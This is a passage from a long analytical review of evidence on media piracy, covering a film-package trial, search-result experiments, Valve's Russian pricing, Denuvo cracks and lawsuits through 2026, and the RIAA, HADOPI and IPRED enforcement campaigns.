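The estimate that these households would pay at most $3.25 a month comes from a statistical model of the sources they used: pay-per-title services, subscriptions, piracy, a combination of these, or none. The model expresses the appeal of each source in dollars. For a household with a perfect fit, the gift reduced the value of piracy by about $6.50 a month. The researchers treated this as the amount the household would pay for a subscription, then halved it because a catalogue of Netflix's size would have a fit of only about 50%.

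The result is very imprecise, since its published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about $7. The $3.25 is described as "at most" because it assumes that 50% is the best fit such a catalogue could achieve, so it is not a statistical upper limit. The researchers acknowledge that offering the package at randomly chosen prices would have been a better test, but the company could not do this for business reasons.

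Nearly a fifth of the BitTorrent users in the comparison group had apparently chosen to pay $13 a month for the same poorly matched package, which is another reason to doubt the $3.25 figure. A household can value a subscription and still pirate whatever it lacks. The $3.25 is therefore better understood as a rough value for the piracy that a subscription replaces than as the most a pirate would pay for one.

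### Does the trial show that legal access can't compete?

Godinho de Matos and colleagues conclude that piracy costs most of these households essentially nothing. They argue that unless that changes, a legal service could win these households over only by offering films much earlier and at much lower prices, which would probably reduce the industry's revenue. TorrentFreak's *Netflix Is Not Going to Kill Piracy, Research Suggests* broadly accepted this but suggested that the industry put more titles on existing services instead of launching new ones.

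Techdirt's *No Shit* called a service with 12% of what a viewer wants "only barely discernible from useless" and argued that an 18% reduction within 45 days should have been the headline.

Techdirt is right about the average result. The package lacked nearly nine in ten of the films a household was likely to want, so its failure to end piracy is weak evidence about a good service. But the fit estimates are also evidence that availability isn't the whole problem. About 74 of every 100 households would normally have used BitTorrent during the trial. If the extrapolation is right, a free package with everything they wanted would have reduced this to about 56.

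The trial's short length probably reduced its effect. Households knew that the package would disappear at the end of January, so they had little reason to abandon a source they would soon need again. A reader commenting on Techdirt's article similarly argued that 45 days is too short to break a habit. The researchers found that people started watching the channels immediately and stopped when the offer ended, so learning to use the package was not a major obstacle, but giving up BitTorrent may take longer.

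The choice of subjects matters even more. All of these households already pirated, and the tracking firm monitored only the most popular BitTorrent files, so it was most likely to notice heavy users. Fewer than 10% of the company's customers generated its file-sharing traffic. The trial could not measure how a good service affects people who had already given up piracy because of it or who would otherwise have started. It is good evidence that committed pirates are hard to convert, but converting them is only part of what legal access might achieve.

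The researchers' centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which receives gifts from the film industry, helped pay for the trial. The researchers state that they worked without outside oversight or editorial control. Random assignment leaves a funder little room to influence the main comparison, but a funder could more easily influence whether the 18% figure is presented as large or small.

### Moving pirate links in search results

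The same centre supported an experiment on making pirated films slightly harder to find. For *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, Sivan, Smith and Telang built their own search engine and recruited people from online survey panels. Each participant chose one of 50 films and used the search engine to find a copy. Participants received a $20 prepaid card and could keep the film and any money left over, so a pirated copy saved them money.

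The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of search results. One showed a major search engine's unaltered results. Another put legal links in the top three positions on each of the ten pages and replaced every pirate link on the first page with a legal one. A third did the reverse. In a separate experiment with people aged 18 to 25 who were in college or had spent at least two years there, the researchers added milder versions that changed only the top three results on the first page.

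| Search results | General sample: chose a legal copy | College-aged sample: chose a legal copy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80% | 62% |
| Legal links promoted | 94% | 92% |
| Legal links promoted, mild version | not tested | 76% |
| Pirate links promoted, mild version | not tested | 48% |
| Pirate links promoted | 57% | 39% |

The general sample had 196 people and the college-aged sample had 234. At those sizes, the effects of the full versions were too large to attribute easily to chance. The mild versions moved people in the expected direction, but the differences were small enough that they could well be due to chance.

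Some participants seemed to want a pirated copy from the start, because their first search included a word such as "download" or "stream" or the name of a pirate site. Among these participants in the general sample, 4 of the 12 who saw unaltered results bought a legal copy, compared with 15 of the 17 who saw results with legal links promoted. In the college-aged sample, the figures were 0 of 13 and 10 of 14. These groups are tiny, and people also type "download" when looking for a legal copy. Still, the results are some evidence that not everyone looking for a free copy will keep clicking until they find one.

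Sivan and colleagues found that participants who had first searched for a legal copy ran an average of 4.2 searches when pirate links came first, compared with 2.7 when the results were unaltered. This suggests that they recognised the pirate links and tried to avoid them, rather than clicking on whatever came first. In a further experiment with 666 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, some saw warnings beside the pirate links. The warnings made no significant difference, either because people already knew which sites were illegal or because they ignored the labels.

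The effects would probably be smaller outside the experiment. The average legal copy cost about $10, and people spend a researcher's money more easily than their own. Sivan and colleagues point out that every group received the same card, so the comparison between groups is protected, but the card could still have made all participants easier to sway. Participants also self-reported where they got the film, and of the 632 people in the general sample who saw the task, only 196 completed everything. Most importantly, the task began with a search engine, whereas a regular pirate may go straight to a favourite site.

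In October 2014 Google announced that it would demote sites that received many valid takedown notices and make legal links more prominent, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Google, Search Ranking, and the Fight Against Piracy*. The policy resembles the experiment, but a search engine covering the whole internet cannot check every link by hand. TorrentFreak's *Search Engines Can Diminish Online Piracy, Research Finds* (2014) reported the researchers' warning that wrongly demoting legitimate sites could have significant social costs.

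### Inconvenience as a lever for both remedies

In the cost model, a viewer may switch to the legal copy if it becomes easier to find or the pirated one becomes harder to find. Promoting legal links does both, so it is an improvement in service, in Newell's sense, and also a mild form of enforcement. Site blocking also works partly by making pirated copies harder to find.

Waiting is another inconvenience. In the household trial, families who didn't have to wait for the films they were likely to want became about 3 percentage points less likely to use BitTorrent. Each day of waiting shrank that reduction by about 0.1 percentage points. Both estimates are only weakly statistically significant.

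The search experiment produced much larger effects than the free package, but this does not show that obstructing piracy works better than improving legal access, because the two samples had different piracy habits. Everyone in the household trial had previously used BitTorrent, while only 33 to 45% of each group in the general search sample reported using torrents or other free sources. Small inconveniences matter most to people who were already close to choosing the other option.

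A later experiment combined a legal offer with a reminder of enforcement. In *Infringing use as a path to legal consumption*, Luo and Mortimer (2023) emailed firms caught using expensive digital images without permission. Every email linked to the licensing page for the image, but some also linked to a much cheaper way to license images. Firms that learned of the cheaper option were 14 times as likely to buy a licence afterwards. The starting rate was extremely low, so most of these firms may still not have bought one. The firms also knew they had been caught, unlike most people who stream pirated films.

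*Internet piracy and book sales* tested enforcement more directly in a year-long field experiment with books. The researchers had unauthorised copies of some titles removed from the internet and left the others alone. Removal greatly reduced the supply of pirated copies, but the increase in sales was too small to distinguish from zero by conventional methods. The researchers estimated an increase of about 9% after combining their data with the results of earlier piracy studies. That estimate depends partly on the earlier studies being right, so it does not independently confirm them.

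## Video games: online stores, copy protection and cracks

Researchers have studied game piracy much less than music or film piracy. The argument that convenient legal access reduces game piracy rests largely on what Valve, which runs the online store Steam, has said about its own business. The strongest causal study of games is about copy protection rather than convenience.

### Valve in Russia

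Valve's favourite example is Russia, where it began releasing its games in Russian and on the same day as elsewhere. In early 2009, according to GamesIndustry.biz, Jason Holtman, who worked on business development at Valve, said Russians read about new games in magazines and wanted to play them, but publishers told them to wait six months, "maybe". ABC News' *Stop Piracy, Release Video Games Worldwide Simultaneously?* quotes him as saying that after Valve moved to same-day release in Moscow and St Petersburg, "piracy rates dropped off significantly."

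Payment options and price also mattered. In October 2011, Valve (2011) announced that Russians could add cash to their Steam accounts at more than 450,000 kiosks. According to Meduza's *Return of the pirates* (2024), big-budget games on Steam in Russia cost half as much at launch as the console versions, at least until 2022. Newell's best example for his claim that piracy is a service problem therefore also involved a large discount.

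GamesIndustry.biz's *Valve* reported that by late 2011 Newell was calling piracy "basically a non-issue for our company". Neither he nor Holtman gave a piracy rate from before or after the changes, or explained how Valve measured piracy. Sales in Russia grew, but probably would have grown anyway as more Russians got online. Game Developer's *Gunning For Russia* (2011) put the number with internet access at 50 to 60 million and expected it to reach 80 million soon.

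According to survey figures from the research firm Newzoo, cited in the same article, 72% of Russian gamers in 2011 admitted to having used file sharing at some point to get PC or Mac games for free, the highest rate in the world. This doesn't contradict Valve, since the question covered every company's games and any time in the past. But it suggests that piracy was still a problem for other publishers, even if Valve had solved its own.

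Nikolay Baryshnikov of 1C, a large Russian games publisher, told Game Developer that a game released in Russia one week late would lose 20 to 30% of its sales, and one released two to four weeks late would lose half. He also said that games without a Russian translation sold a tenth as well. These estimates come from a company that made money by translating and distributing foreign games. Smith and Telang found that DVDs lost only 2 to 3% of sales for every ten days of delay. Games may well be more sensitive to delay than DVDs, particularly in a country with so much piracy, but I would treat Baryshnikov's numbers as rough guesses.

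Meduza's games expert, Mikhail Gerasimov, thinks that piracy in Russia fell between the early 2010s and 2022, and that Steam was the main reason. He also credits copy protection that took pirates longer to break, consoles that were harder to hack, and permanent blocking of pirate sites. Most of these changes came too late to explain the drop Holtman described in 2009, but they make it hard to attribute the later decline to Steam alone.

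### When Russians could no longer pay

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian bank cards stopped working on Steam, and many publishers, including Microsoft, Electronic Arts and Ubisoft, stopped selling in Russia. Russians could still log in and play the games they already owned, as NGL.media's *Fun smuggling* (2026) describes, but to buy new ones they had to find an intermediary or pretend to be in another country.

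XYZ School, a Russian games college, surveyed 1,500 people in June 2023. According to PC Gamer's *As the games industry freezes out Russia, Russians double-down on piracy*, 69% said they had pirated at least one game in 2022, and 51% said they had pirated more than the year before. Yegor Tomsky, who runs a Moscow games studio, said that buying a game now took the same steps as pirating one, "so everyone chooses to save money."

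This supports Newell in one respect, because people apparently pirated more when buying became a nuisance. But Tomsky's explanation implies that price had mattered all along, since people had paid for convenience and chose the free option once buying was as inconvenient as pirating.

Other gamers in Russia went to some trouble to keep paying for games. In an earlier XYZ School survey, reported in WN Hub's *more than a quarter of gamers in Russia buy games through intermediaries* (2023), 27% of gamers bought game keys from intermediaries, 26% used third-party services to top up their accounts and 19% changed their region or used a VPN. Conscience may be part of the reason, since almost all of the 31% who told XYZ School they hadn't pirated anything said they personally objected to piracy.

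This evidence is a weak natural experiment. The respondents were mostly people already interested in games, there is no comparison country, and several things changed together: many games became unavailable at any price, household budgets came under pressure, and Russian officials began openly encouraging piracy of foreign works. XYZ School's surveys also look noisy. The share of respondents who bought a game after trying a pirated copy rose from 53% to 68% within about half a year, according to WN Hub's *68% of Russian gamers purchase licenses after testing pirated versions of games* (2024), and it is hard to think of anything that would change habits so fast. Meduza's conclusion that piracy has clearly risen, but by an amount nobody can measure, seems right.

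### Regional pricing

Steam now lets publishers set separate prices in 37 currencies. Valve's *Pricing*, a guide for publishers, suggests converting a dollar price by exchange rate, by local purchasing power, or by a mixture that also includes the local cost of similar entertainment. Publishers can ignore these suggestions.

Regional pricing can avoid the trade-off in the cost model, where a price low enough to win over pirates also reduces what the seller earns from everyone else. If a $60 game sells for $20 in a poorer country, the seller can attract people there who would otherwise pirate it and still charge Americans $60.

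| Country | Gamers who had ever used file sharing to get PC or Mac games for free (2011) |
|---|---|
| Russia | 72% |
| Brazil | 64% |
| France | 37% |
| United States | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 30% |
| Germany | 22% |

The two poorer countries have by far the highest rates. Income can't fully explain the differences, because the French rate is well above the German one. The survey doesn't separate rich and poor gamers within a country.

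Buyers can exploit regional pricing by pretending to live somewhere cheaper. The studio behind *Dead Cells* found that Argentina and Turkey's share of its sales was three to four times their share of its players. Its prices there were 70 to 90% lower than elsewhere, according to PC Gamer's *Steam's recommended prices go way up in many countries*, and the studio concluded that people were switching region to get them.

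In 2022 Valve raised its recommended prices by 454% in Turkish lira and 485% in Argentine pesos, PC Gamer reported. Valve later replaced both currencies on Steam with dollar prices, which it recommended setting below the American level. Much of the increase probably made up for the collapse of the two currencies. Comparing piracy in these countries with piracy in places where prices barely changed would still test Newell's view of pricing better than anything Valve has published, but nobody seems to have done it.

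Valve's experiments suggest that price matters a lot to buyers, at least when they notice a change. Newell told the Seattle conference that a heavily promoted 75% discount multiplied a game's revenue by 40, according to GeekWire. At a quarter of the price, that means about 160 times as many copies sold. Revenue had stayed constant when Valve changed prices without announcing it, so much of the increase must have come from the publicity. Newell didn't say how many of the new buyers had been pirates.

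### Why a copied game can be worth less than a copied film

A pirated film can be as good as the original because a film is complete once someone has the file. Many games need more than the file. An online game needs a server that connects players, and the company that runs the server can refuse anyone without a valid account. The company also keeps changing the game, so a pirated copy soon goes out of date. In the cost model, pirating an online game therefore has a large misfit cost, while pirating a film has none.

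In a 2009 speech, Newell said that companies should think of games as a service rather than a product (Techdirt, *Valve Exec Explains How To Compete With Piracy*, 2009). Valve gave away new material for games that people had already bought, and Holtman said that this produced spikes in sales of several titles, including the online shooter *Team Fortress 2* (GameWatcher, 2009).

Anyone can download a free-to-play game legally, so there is no point in pirating it, and the company earns money by selling items inside the game. Valve made *Team Fortress 2* free to play in 2011, and its user base grew fivefold. Newell said that 20 to 30% of the game's players bought something, compared with 2 to 3% in many of Valve's partners' free-to-play games. Peter Warman of Newzoo told Game Developer that Russian companies had adopted the model partly because piracy hardly affects it. He also said that perhaps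 10% of players spent extravagantly, some as much as $5,000 a month, so the model's revenue depends partly on a small number of very heavy spenders.

One reason to be careful with Valve's testimony is that several of its most successful games, including *Counter-Strike* and *Team Fortress 2*, are mainly played online, where a pirated copy is a poor substitute. A company that sells single-player games with a story that ends can't assume that good service will help it as much. The limited value of pirated copies also fits the finding by van der Ende and colleagues that games piracy led to extra legal purchases, which they attributed to sales of bonus content, although that estimate was shaky.

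### What a crack costs a publisher

Publishers of single-player games have relied more on DRM. The best-known system, Denuvo, makes a game harder to tamper with, so its copy protection is harder to remove. A "crack" is an altered version of the game without that protection.

In a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Entertainment Computing*, the economist William Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo copy protection that came out on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones would be misleading if crackers went for the most popular titles first. But Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings predicted how quickly a game would be cracked, according to heise online's *Games*, and TechSpot adds that genre and popularity didn't either. He therefore treated the timing of cracks as random and compared games that lost their protection early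 with similar games that still had it.

WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) breaks down his estimates by when a game is cracked. The last column applies them to a hypothetical game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it.

| When the crack appears | Estimated loss of revenue | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | 20% | $10 million |
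| Six weeks after release | 5% | $2.5 million |
| Twelve weeks after release | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Delaying a crack from the release week to the sixth week would therefore save this publisher $7.5 million, and a further six-week delay would save at most $2.5 million more. Volckmann concludes that publishers have little justification for keeping Denuvo longer than three months. Some large publishers, including Ubisoft and Square Enix, already remove it some months after release, according to TechSpot.

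The 20% loss for an early crack is plausible. It is close to the 19.1% loss that Ma and colleagues found for films that leaked before their cinema release, and in both cases the pirated copy appears when demand is highest. The 20% estimate is also far more informative than the industry's own figures. According to DSOGaming, Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, once counted 355,664 illegal downloads of a sports game in two weeks and put the potential loss at $21.3 million. That is about $60 per download, which would be correct only if every pirate would have bought the game at full price.

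Still, 86 games is a small sample, so finding no pattern in it doesn't prove that the timing was random. If crackers preferred games that were going to sell unusually well for reasons price and ratings don't capture, the true loss would be larger than the estimate.

I'm less convinced by the estimate for week twelve. Heise online and TechSpot both describe results for the first twelve weeks. If the revenue totals stop there, a crack in week twelve can reduce them very little, whatever its effect on later sales. The case for removing Denuvo then depends on Volckmann's observation that games earn very little after twelve weeks. That is probably true of most games, but one that sells well in discount promotions for years, as some of Valve's have, could be an exception.

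### The cost to paying players

All 86 games had Denuvo, so Volckmann's estimates show what a publisher loses when the protection fails, but not how much more a game would have sold without Denuvo. Some people refuse to buy games with Denuvo, and others complain that it slows their computers down. RSM's *Studie* mentions research at the Rotterdam School of Management suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it. Ratings are an imperfect measure of harm, because people who dislike DRM on principle may leave bad reviews of games that run well.

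*Guideline for the Production of Digital Rights Management (DRM)* (2023) explains that GOG, an online shop created by the Polish company CD Projekt, sells every game without DRM, including games that have DRM in other shops. GOG's survival shows that some people will pay for files they could easily copy, but not whether DRM would have raised or lowered sales of the same games.

Publishers also choose which games to sell on GOG, and when. Releasing a game there on the first day gives pirates a copy without DRM, so DRM in other shops no longer protects it. A publisher that expects heavy losses from piracy would therefore wait or stay away, which makes GOG's games unrepresentative. Zhang's study of EMI avoided some of this problem by following sales of the same albums before and after the label dropped DRM. A similar study of games that lose Denuvo after a few months would be useful, since it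 could also test whether people who had refused to buy them then do so.

### Denuvo in 2025 and 2026

Volckmann's advice depends on Denuvo lasting for at least part of the launch period, and that is now doubtful. In late 2025 pirates found a way to run protected games without fully cracking them. By April 2026 they reported that every game with Denuvo had been either cracked or bypassed, according to Tom's Hardware. Outlook Respawn reported that the first full crack of a 2026 game took just over a month, and that the bypass can let pirates play games from the day of release.

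VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that a bypass requires people to give a hacker's software deep access to their computers, and that some prefer to wait for a proper crack. A bypass is therefore a riskier form of piracy and probably displaces fewer sales. If it were as good as a crack, Denuvo would now be protecting very little. Volckmann's data end in 2022, so they can't be used to estimate the difference in lost sales.

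The games company 2K and Denuvo reportedly responded by making several games check in online every 14 days. Unlike most DRM, this inconveniences both paying customers and pirates who use the bypass. VGC's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* points out that someone who hasn't played for two weeks may be unable to start a game they own on a portable device without an internet connection. Full cracks remove Denuvo entirely, so people who download them avoid this problem.

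In September 2026 Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 in California over 26 games, including *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Hogwarts Legacy*. It asked for damages and an order against cracking any "past, present, or future" game. Voices38 replied on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal." In October game publishers asked the US government for help dealing with the cracker, according to GRYOnline.pl's *Wydawcy gier mają dość hakera łamiącego Denuvo*.

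A lawsuit that stops even one cracker could delay many cracks, because very few people can defeat Denuvo. The suit seems to have frightened DenuvOwO, a group that had helped develop the bypass. It announced that it was closing after Denuvo sought a court order to identify voices38 (Sobiraj, 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*). But players need only one working copy, so a single determined cracker can undo much of the benefit.

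Voices38 has so far been that cracker. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that Denuvo obtained court permission to request account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, but learned nothing that identified the person. Reddit refused to hand anything over, and voices38 deleted one Steam account on the day the court approved the requests. New cracks were still appearing in late November, when Denuvo asked the court for more time, until 15 March, to try internet providers and a cryptocurrency exchange.

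## Lawsuits and warnings aimed at individual file-sharers

In 2003, tens of millions of people were sharing music, and stopping any one of them would have made little difference. The American record labels could sue only a tiny fraction of them, so the lawsuits would reduce piracy only if they frightened the rest.

### The American lawsuits, 2003 to 2008

The labels ran the campaign through their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). Its investigators used ordinary file-sharing software to find people offering the labels' songs and noted their IP addresses. Only the internet provider could match an address to a customer. According to *RIAA v. The People*, a history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed the campaign, the RIAA at first got customers' names with a special subpoena that didn't need a judge's approval. It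 announced its first 261 lawsuits on 8 September 2003. That December an appeals court ruled that the subpoena didn't cover file-sharing, so the labels began suing unnamed "John Does" and asking courts to make the providers identify them.

The labels had sued 16,087 people by the end of 2005. By the end of 2008 they had opened legal proceedings against about 35,000, according to *Music Industry to Abandon Mass Suits* (McBride and Smith, 2008). Most defendants settled for between $3,000 and $11,000. In 2007 the RIAA also began sending letters to college students, offering to settle for about $3,000 before it sued, and set up a website where students could pay by credit card.

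Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota mother, was the first to take her case to trial. The labels sued her over 24 songs, and three juries awarded them damages (*Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset*, Eighth Circuit, 2012).

| Trial | Jury's award | Per song | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $222,000 | $9,250 | The judge ordered a new trial because he had misinstructed the jury |
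| 2009 | $1,920,000 | $80,000 | The judge cut the award to $54,000, and the labels chose a new trial |
| 2010 | $1,500,000 | $62,500 | The judge again cut the award to $54,000, and the labels appealed |

The appeals court set the damages at $222,000. The labels had asked for this smaller sum in the hope of getting a ruling that offering a song for download is illegal even without proof that anyone downloaded it, but the court declined to decide that point.

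The other well-known defendant, Joel Tenenbaum, admitted at trial that he had distributed as many as 5,000 songs, after earlier blaming burglars and a foster child. The jury awarded $675,000 for 30 of them. Tenenbaum put the actual harm at no more than $450, the price of 30 albums, but the First Circuit upheld the full award in *Sony BMG Music Entm't v. Tenenbaum* (2013). The court reasoned that Congress meant such damages to deter others as well as compensate the labels.

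An ordinary file-sharer faced a much smaller risk. Legal proceedings against 35,000 people over five years average about 7,000 a year. *RIAA Claims Scale-Down Of US Copyright Litigation; Details Of New Plan Unclear* (Gain, 2008) gives the RIAA's figure of 7.8 million American households using file-sharing networks to download music in March 2007. A household therefore had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of facing legal proceedings in a given year. If each case settled for $4,000, the average cost would be about $3.60 per household a year, or less than a cent per song for someone who downloaded ten songs a week. Heavy uploaders faced a higher risk because investigators looked for uploaders. But for most people, the lawsuits could add much to the perceived cost of piracy only if those people greatly overestimated the risk.

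### Who cut back, and why the files stayed available

The first surveys suggested that the lawsuits had frightened many people. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004) reported that the share of online Americans who downloaded music had halved since the lawsuits began, from 29% in March 2003 to 14% that November and December. But these surveys asked people to admit to something that might get them sued, and Pew acknowledged that the publicity may have affected the answers. Another survey found that file-sharing rose by 14% between September and November.

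*Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) directly observed the activity of 2,056 users of Kazaa, then the most popular file-sharing network, from March 2003 to March 2004. This period covered the RIAA's announcement that it would sue, the first lawsuits, the court ruling against its subpoenas and the first John Doe suits. Over the four events, most heavy sharers reduced the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90%, according to passages quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012). Most lighter sharers cut back to about a third of their original level. After the ruling made it harder for the RIAA to identify people, those still on the network became more active again.

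Yet plenty of music remained available. Suppose 10,000 people share a hit song and 50 share an obscure one. If nine in ten sharers of each song stop, the hit still has 1,000 sources, far more than a downloader needs, while the obscure song has five. The labels also sued only uploaders, so someone could empty their shared folder and keep downloading, which means a 90% fall in the files a person shares doesn't imply a 90% fall in that person's piracy.

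The fall may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers chose subjects from the 6,000 most active users, and people picked at a peak of activity tend to become less active anyway. No comparable group was safe from the lawsuits, so the study can't separate this tendency from the effect of fear. Some users may also have moved to other networks. The timing, particularly the rebound after the court ruling, still points to a real effect. Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggested that the industry might do better by experimenting with new business strategies than by suing potential customers.

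The longer record is harder to interpret. The tracking company BigChampagne found that traffic on file-sharing networks doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. The RIAA preferred to count the households that shared files, which rose only from 6.9 million in April 2003 to 7.8 million in March 2007, while the number with broadband more than doubled. If file-sharing had grown in line with broadband, nearly 14 million households would have been sharing files by 2007. The lawsuits may have prevented some of that growth, but people who got broadband later may also have cared less about downloading music.

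### Why the labels stopped

In December 2008 the RIAA said it would end its mass lawsuits and instead ask internet providers to forward warnings to their customers. But Ray Beckerman, a lawyer who had defended people against the RIAA, told Gain that the RIAA had just filed hundreds of new suits. It had kept the right to sue heavy sharers and people who ignored repeated warnings, and it continued with the cases already in court.

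The lawsuits made more people aware that free downloading was illegal. In the RIAA's own surveys, the share who knew this rose from 37% in 2003 to 73%. But in an April 2004 survey cited by EFF, 88% of children aged 8 to 18 believed that downloading from file-sharing networks was illegal, and 56% still did it.

The campaign was also expensive, and a Sony executive called it a "money pit". It badly damaged the industry's reputation because the labels' targets included several single mothers, a 12-year-old girl in public housing and a woman who had died months earlier. Warnings looked like a cheaper way to reach far more people, and the RIAA's chairman, Mitch Bainwol, argued that the wider reach would itself deter file-sharing.

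An IP address doesn't show who was using the connection, so mistakes were inevitable. In the first round, the RIAA accused a Massachusetts grandmother of using Kazaa to download rap, although she had a Macintosh and Kazaa ran only on Windows. The RIAA withdrew the case. *Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2008) explains that settling usually cost less than hiring a lawyer. Other innocent people therefore probably paid, so the number of settlements doesn't reliably show how many defendants had shared music.

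### France's HADOPI law

France's approach centred on warnings. Its HADOPI law, named after the agency that ran the scheme, provided for an emailed warning, then a registered letter. After a third detection within a year, the agency could refer the case to a criminal court, which could suspend the person's internet access for up to a month.

Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, used France's HADOPI law as a natural experiment. The four major labels gave them weekly iTunes sales data from July 2008 to May 2011 for France and the five other European countries with the highest iTunes sales: the UK, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales moved with the others until March 2009, when the National Assembly began debating the bill and French Google searches for "HADOPI" jumped. Over the next two years, French sales of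 songs and albums averaged 22 to 25% more than the trend in the other countries predicted. If the law had no effect, a gap this large in song sales would appear by chance about 3% of the time, according to the researchers' test.

The rise began well before anyone faced punishment. The law took effect in October 2009, the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010, and it had imposed no penalties by the end of the study. The researchers suggest news coverage left many people unsure whether the law was already in force.

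Sales of rap and hip-hop, which people pirate heavily, rose by 30%, compared with 7% for a group of less pirated genres that included classical and jazz. One would expect this difference if the law was turning pirates into customers. But by the researchers' test, the figure for rap and hip-hop would arise by chance about half the time, so the genre comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

The percentages also cover only a small part of the market. About 80% of French music sales in 2011 were physical, and the researchers had no data on them. If all digital sales gained 22.5% and physical sales didn't change, the law would have raised total music sales by about 4%. IFPI, which had an interest in the result, paid Danaher to present the study and write a non-technical version, though the researchers say they did the research independently.

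Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012) argued that growing iPhone sales explained the increase, since new iPhone owners have a reason to use iTunes. The objection was reasonable, but in *Copyright Enforcement in the Digital Age* (2015), Danaher, Smith and Telang report that the effect remained after they controlled for French sales of Apple devices.

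### French pirates who weren't deterred

Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) surveyed French internet users and reached a very different conclusion in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*. People who thought HADOPI was likely to catch them were no less likely to pirate than people who thought it wasn't. Those who pirated on file-sharing networks didn't download less if they thought the risk was high.

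The researchers' model offers a simple explanation for the first of these findings. A first warning carries no penalty, so someone who has never received one loses nothing by starting to pirate. They can wait for the warning and then decide whether to stop. The model does predict that people will download less to delay the warning, but the survey showed no sign of this.

HADOPI also monitored only file-sharing networks. People with many friends who pirated tended to use direct downloads and other sources that the agency didn't monitor. For them, the law made one kind of piracy riskier but gave them no new reason to choose legal music over the other kinds.

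Arnold and colleagues conclude that fear of punishment can't explain the rise in iTunes sales, and attribute it to public education and better information about legal services. The agency ran an education campaign, and the sales study can't separate its effect from that of the warnings. But sales began to rise in March 2009, before the agency could have run any campaign. News coverage is a more likely explanation for that early rise, and people could have learned from it about legal services as well as penalties.

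The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The survey compares French people who saw a high risk with those who saw a low one. If the publicity had frightened everyone equally, this comparison would show no effect, even if piracy had fallen across the whole country. Heavy pirates may also know better how rarely anyone gets caught, and people may misreport illegal behaviour. The survey is good evidence that many pirates carried on, but weaker evidence that the law had no effect on anyone.

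A later study by Ruben Savelkoul of KU Leuven compared French music sales in the years after the law. TorrentFreak's *French Anti Piracy Law Decreased Music Consumption Variety, Research Suggests* (2019) reports that the law seems to have narrowed the range of music people consumed. This may be because some people had used piracy to discover lesser-known artists, as Zhang's results on copy protection also suggest.

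### Sweden's short-lived increase

In April 2009 Sweden introduced a law, IPRED, that made it easier for rightsholders to identify the person behind an IP address. Adermon and Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland. According to a summary by Danaher and colleagues, Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% in the first six months, and music sales rose by 36% relative to the other two countries. Digital sales rose more than physical sales.

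Adermon and Liang inferred that piracy had fallen by 32%, which implies that file-sharing made up about half of Swedish traffic. The conversion from traffic to piracy is uncertain, but the traffic figures are still useful because the French sales study did not measure piracy directly. A Swedish court convicted the founders of The Pirate Bay that same month, so the new law may not have caused the whole decline.

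After six months, piracy and music sales had both returned almost to their earlier levels. Only a few cases had reached the courts, and Adermon and Liang suggest that Swedes stopped believing anyone would enforce the law. Spotify was also growing in Sweden then, but that would not explain why piracy recovered.

### No effect at the box office

In his 2017 paper, *Graduated response policies to digital piracy*, McKenzie found no increase in cinema revenue after six countries adopted graduated response laws. In their 2020 review, Danaher and colleagues suggest that piracy may have been doing cinemas too little harm for such laws to make a visible difference.

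This is plausible. Poort and colleagues estimated that piracy reduced cinema visits to blockbusters by 4.3%. A law that cut piracy by a third, as IPRED may have done at first, would recover only about 1.4% of those visits, which would be hard to detect when box office revenue depends so much on which films come out. McKenzie's result is therefore a reason not to expect much benefit for cinemas, but it doesn't show that the laws failed to reduce piracy.

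### Why fear works, and why it fades

In the cost model, the legal risk in c is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity, as the pirate perceives them. Publicity can raise the perceived chance for millions of people at once, even if the actual chance is tiny. This would explain why French sales rose before France's law took effect, and why the impact of Sweden's law faded even though the law stayed the same. It also fits the behavior of the American file-sharers who became more active after the RIAA lost its subpoena case.

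Someone who pirates for a year without receiving a letter, and whose friends haven't received one either, has good reason to lower their estimate of the risk. People also learn which kinds of piracy nobody is monitoring. EFF notes that news stories about the American lawsuits moved from the front pages to the back and then mostly disappeared.

The French effect lasted at least two years, longer than the Swedish one. Danaher and colleagues think the warnings may have helped by reminding people of the law. Arnold and colleagues report how many people reached each stage of the scheme.

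| Stage, from October 2010 to about the end of 2013 | Number |
|---|---|
| First warnings | 2.4 million |
| Second warnings | 250,000 |
| Third warnings | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Cases that led to legal action | 54 |

Only about one first warning in ten led to a second. Many of the other recipients may have kept sharing files without being detected, because the law required the agency to monitor people at random and forbade it to target those it had already warned. The low rate of second warnings therefore doesn't show that most people stopped. There was about one legal case for every 44,000 first warnings, so anyone who knew the figures had little reason to fear one.

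An agency could keep the perceived risk high by punishing many more people, but this would bring back the expense, the mistaken accusations and the hostility that led the American labels to give up. Danaher and colleagues suggest that these problems are why rightsholders and governments have shifted their efforts from users to pirate suppliers.

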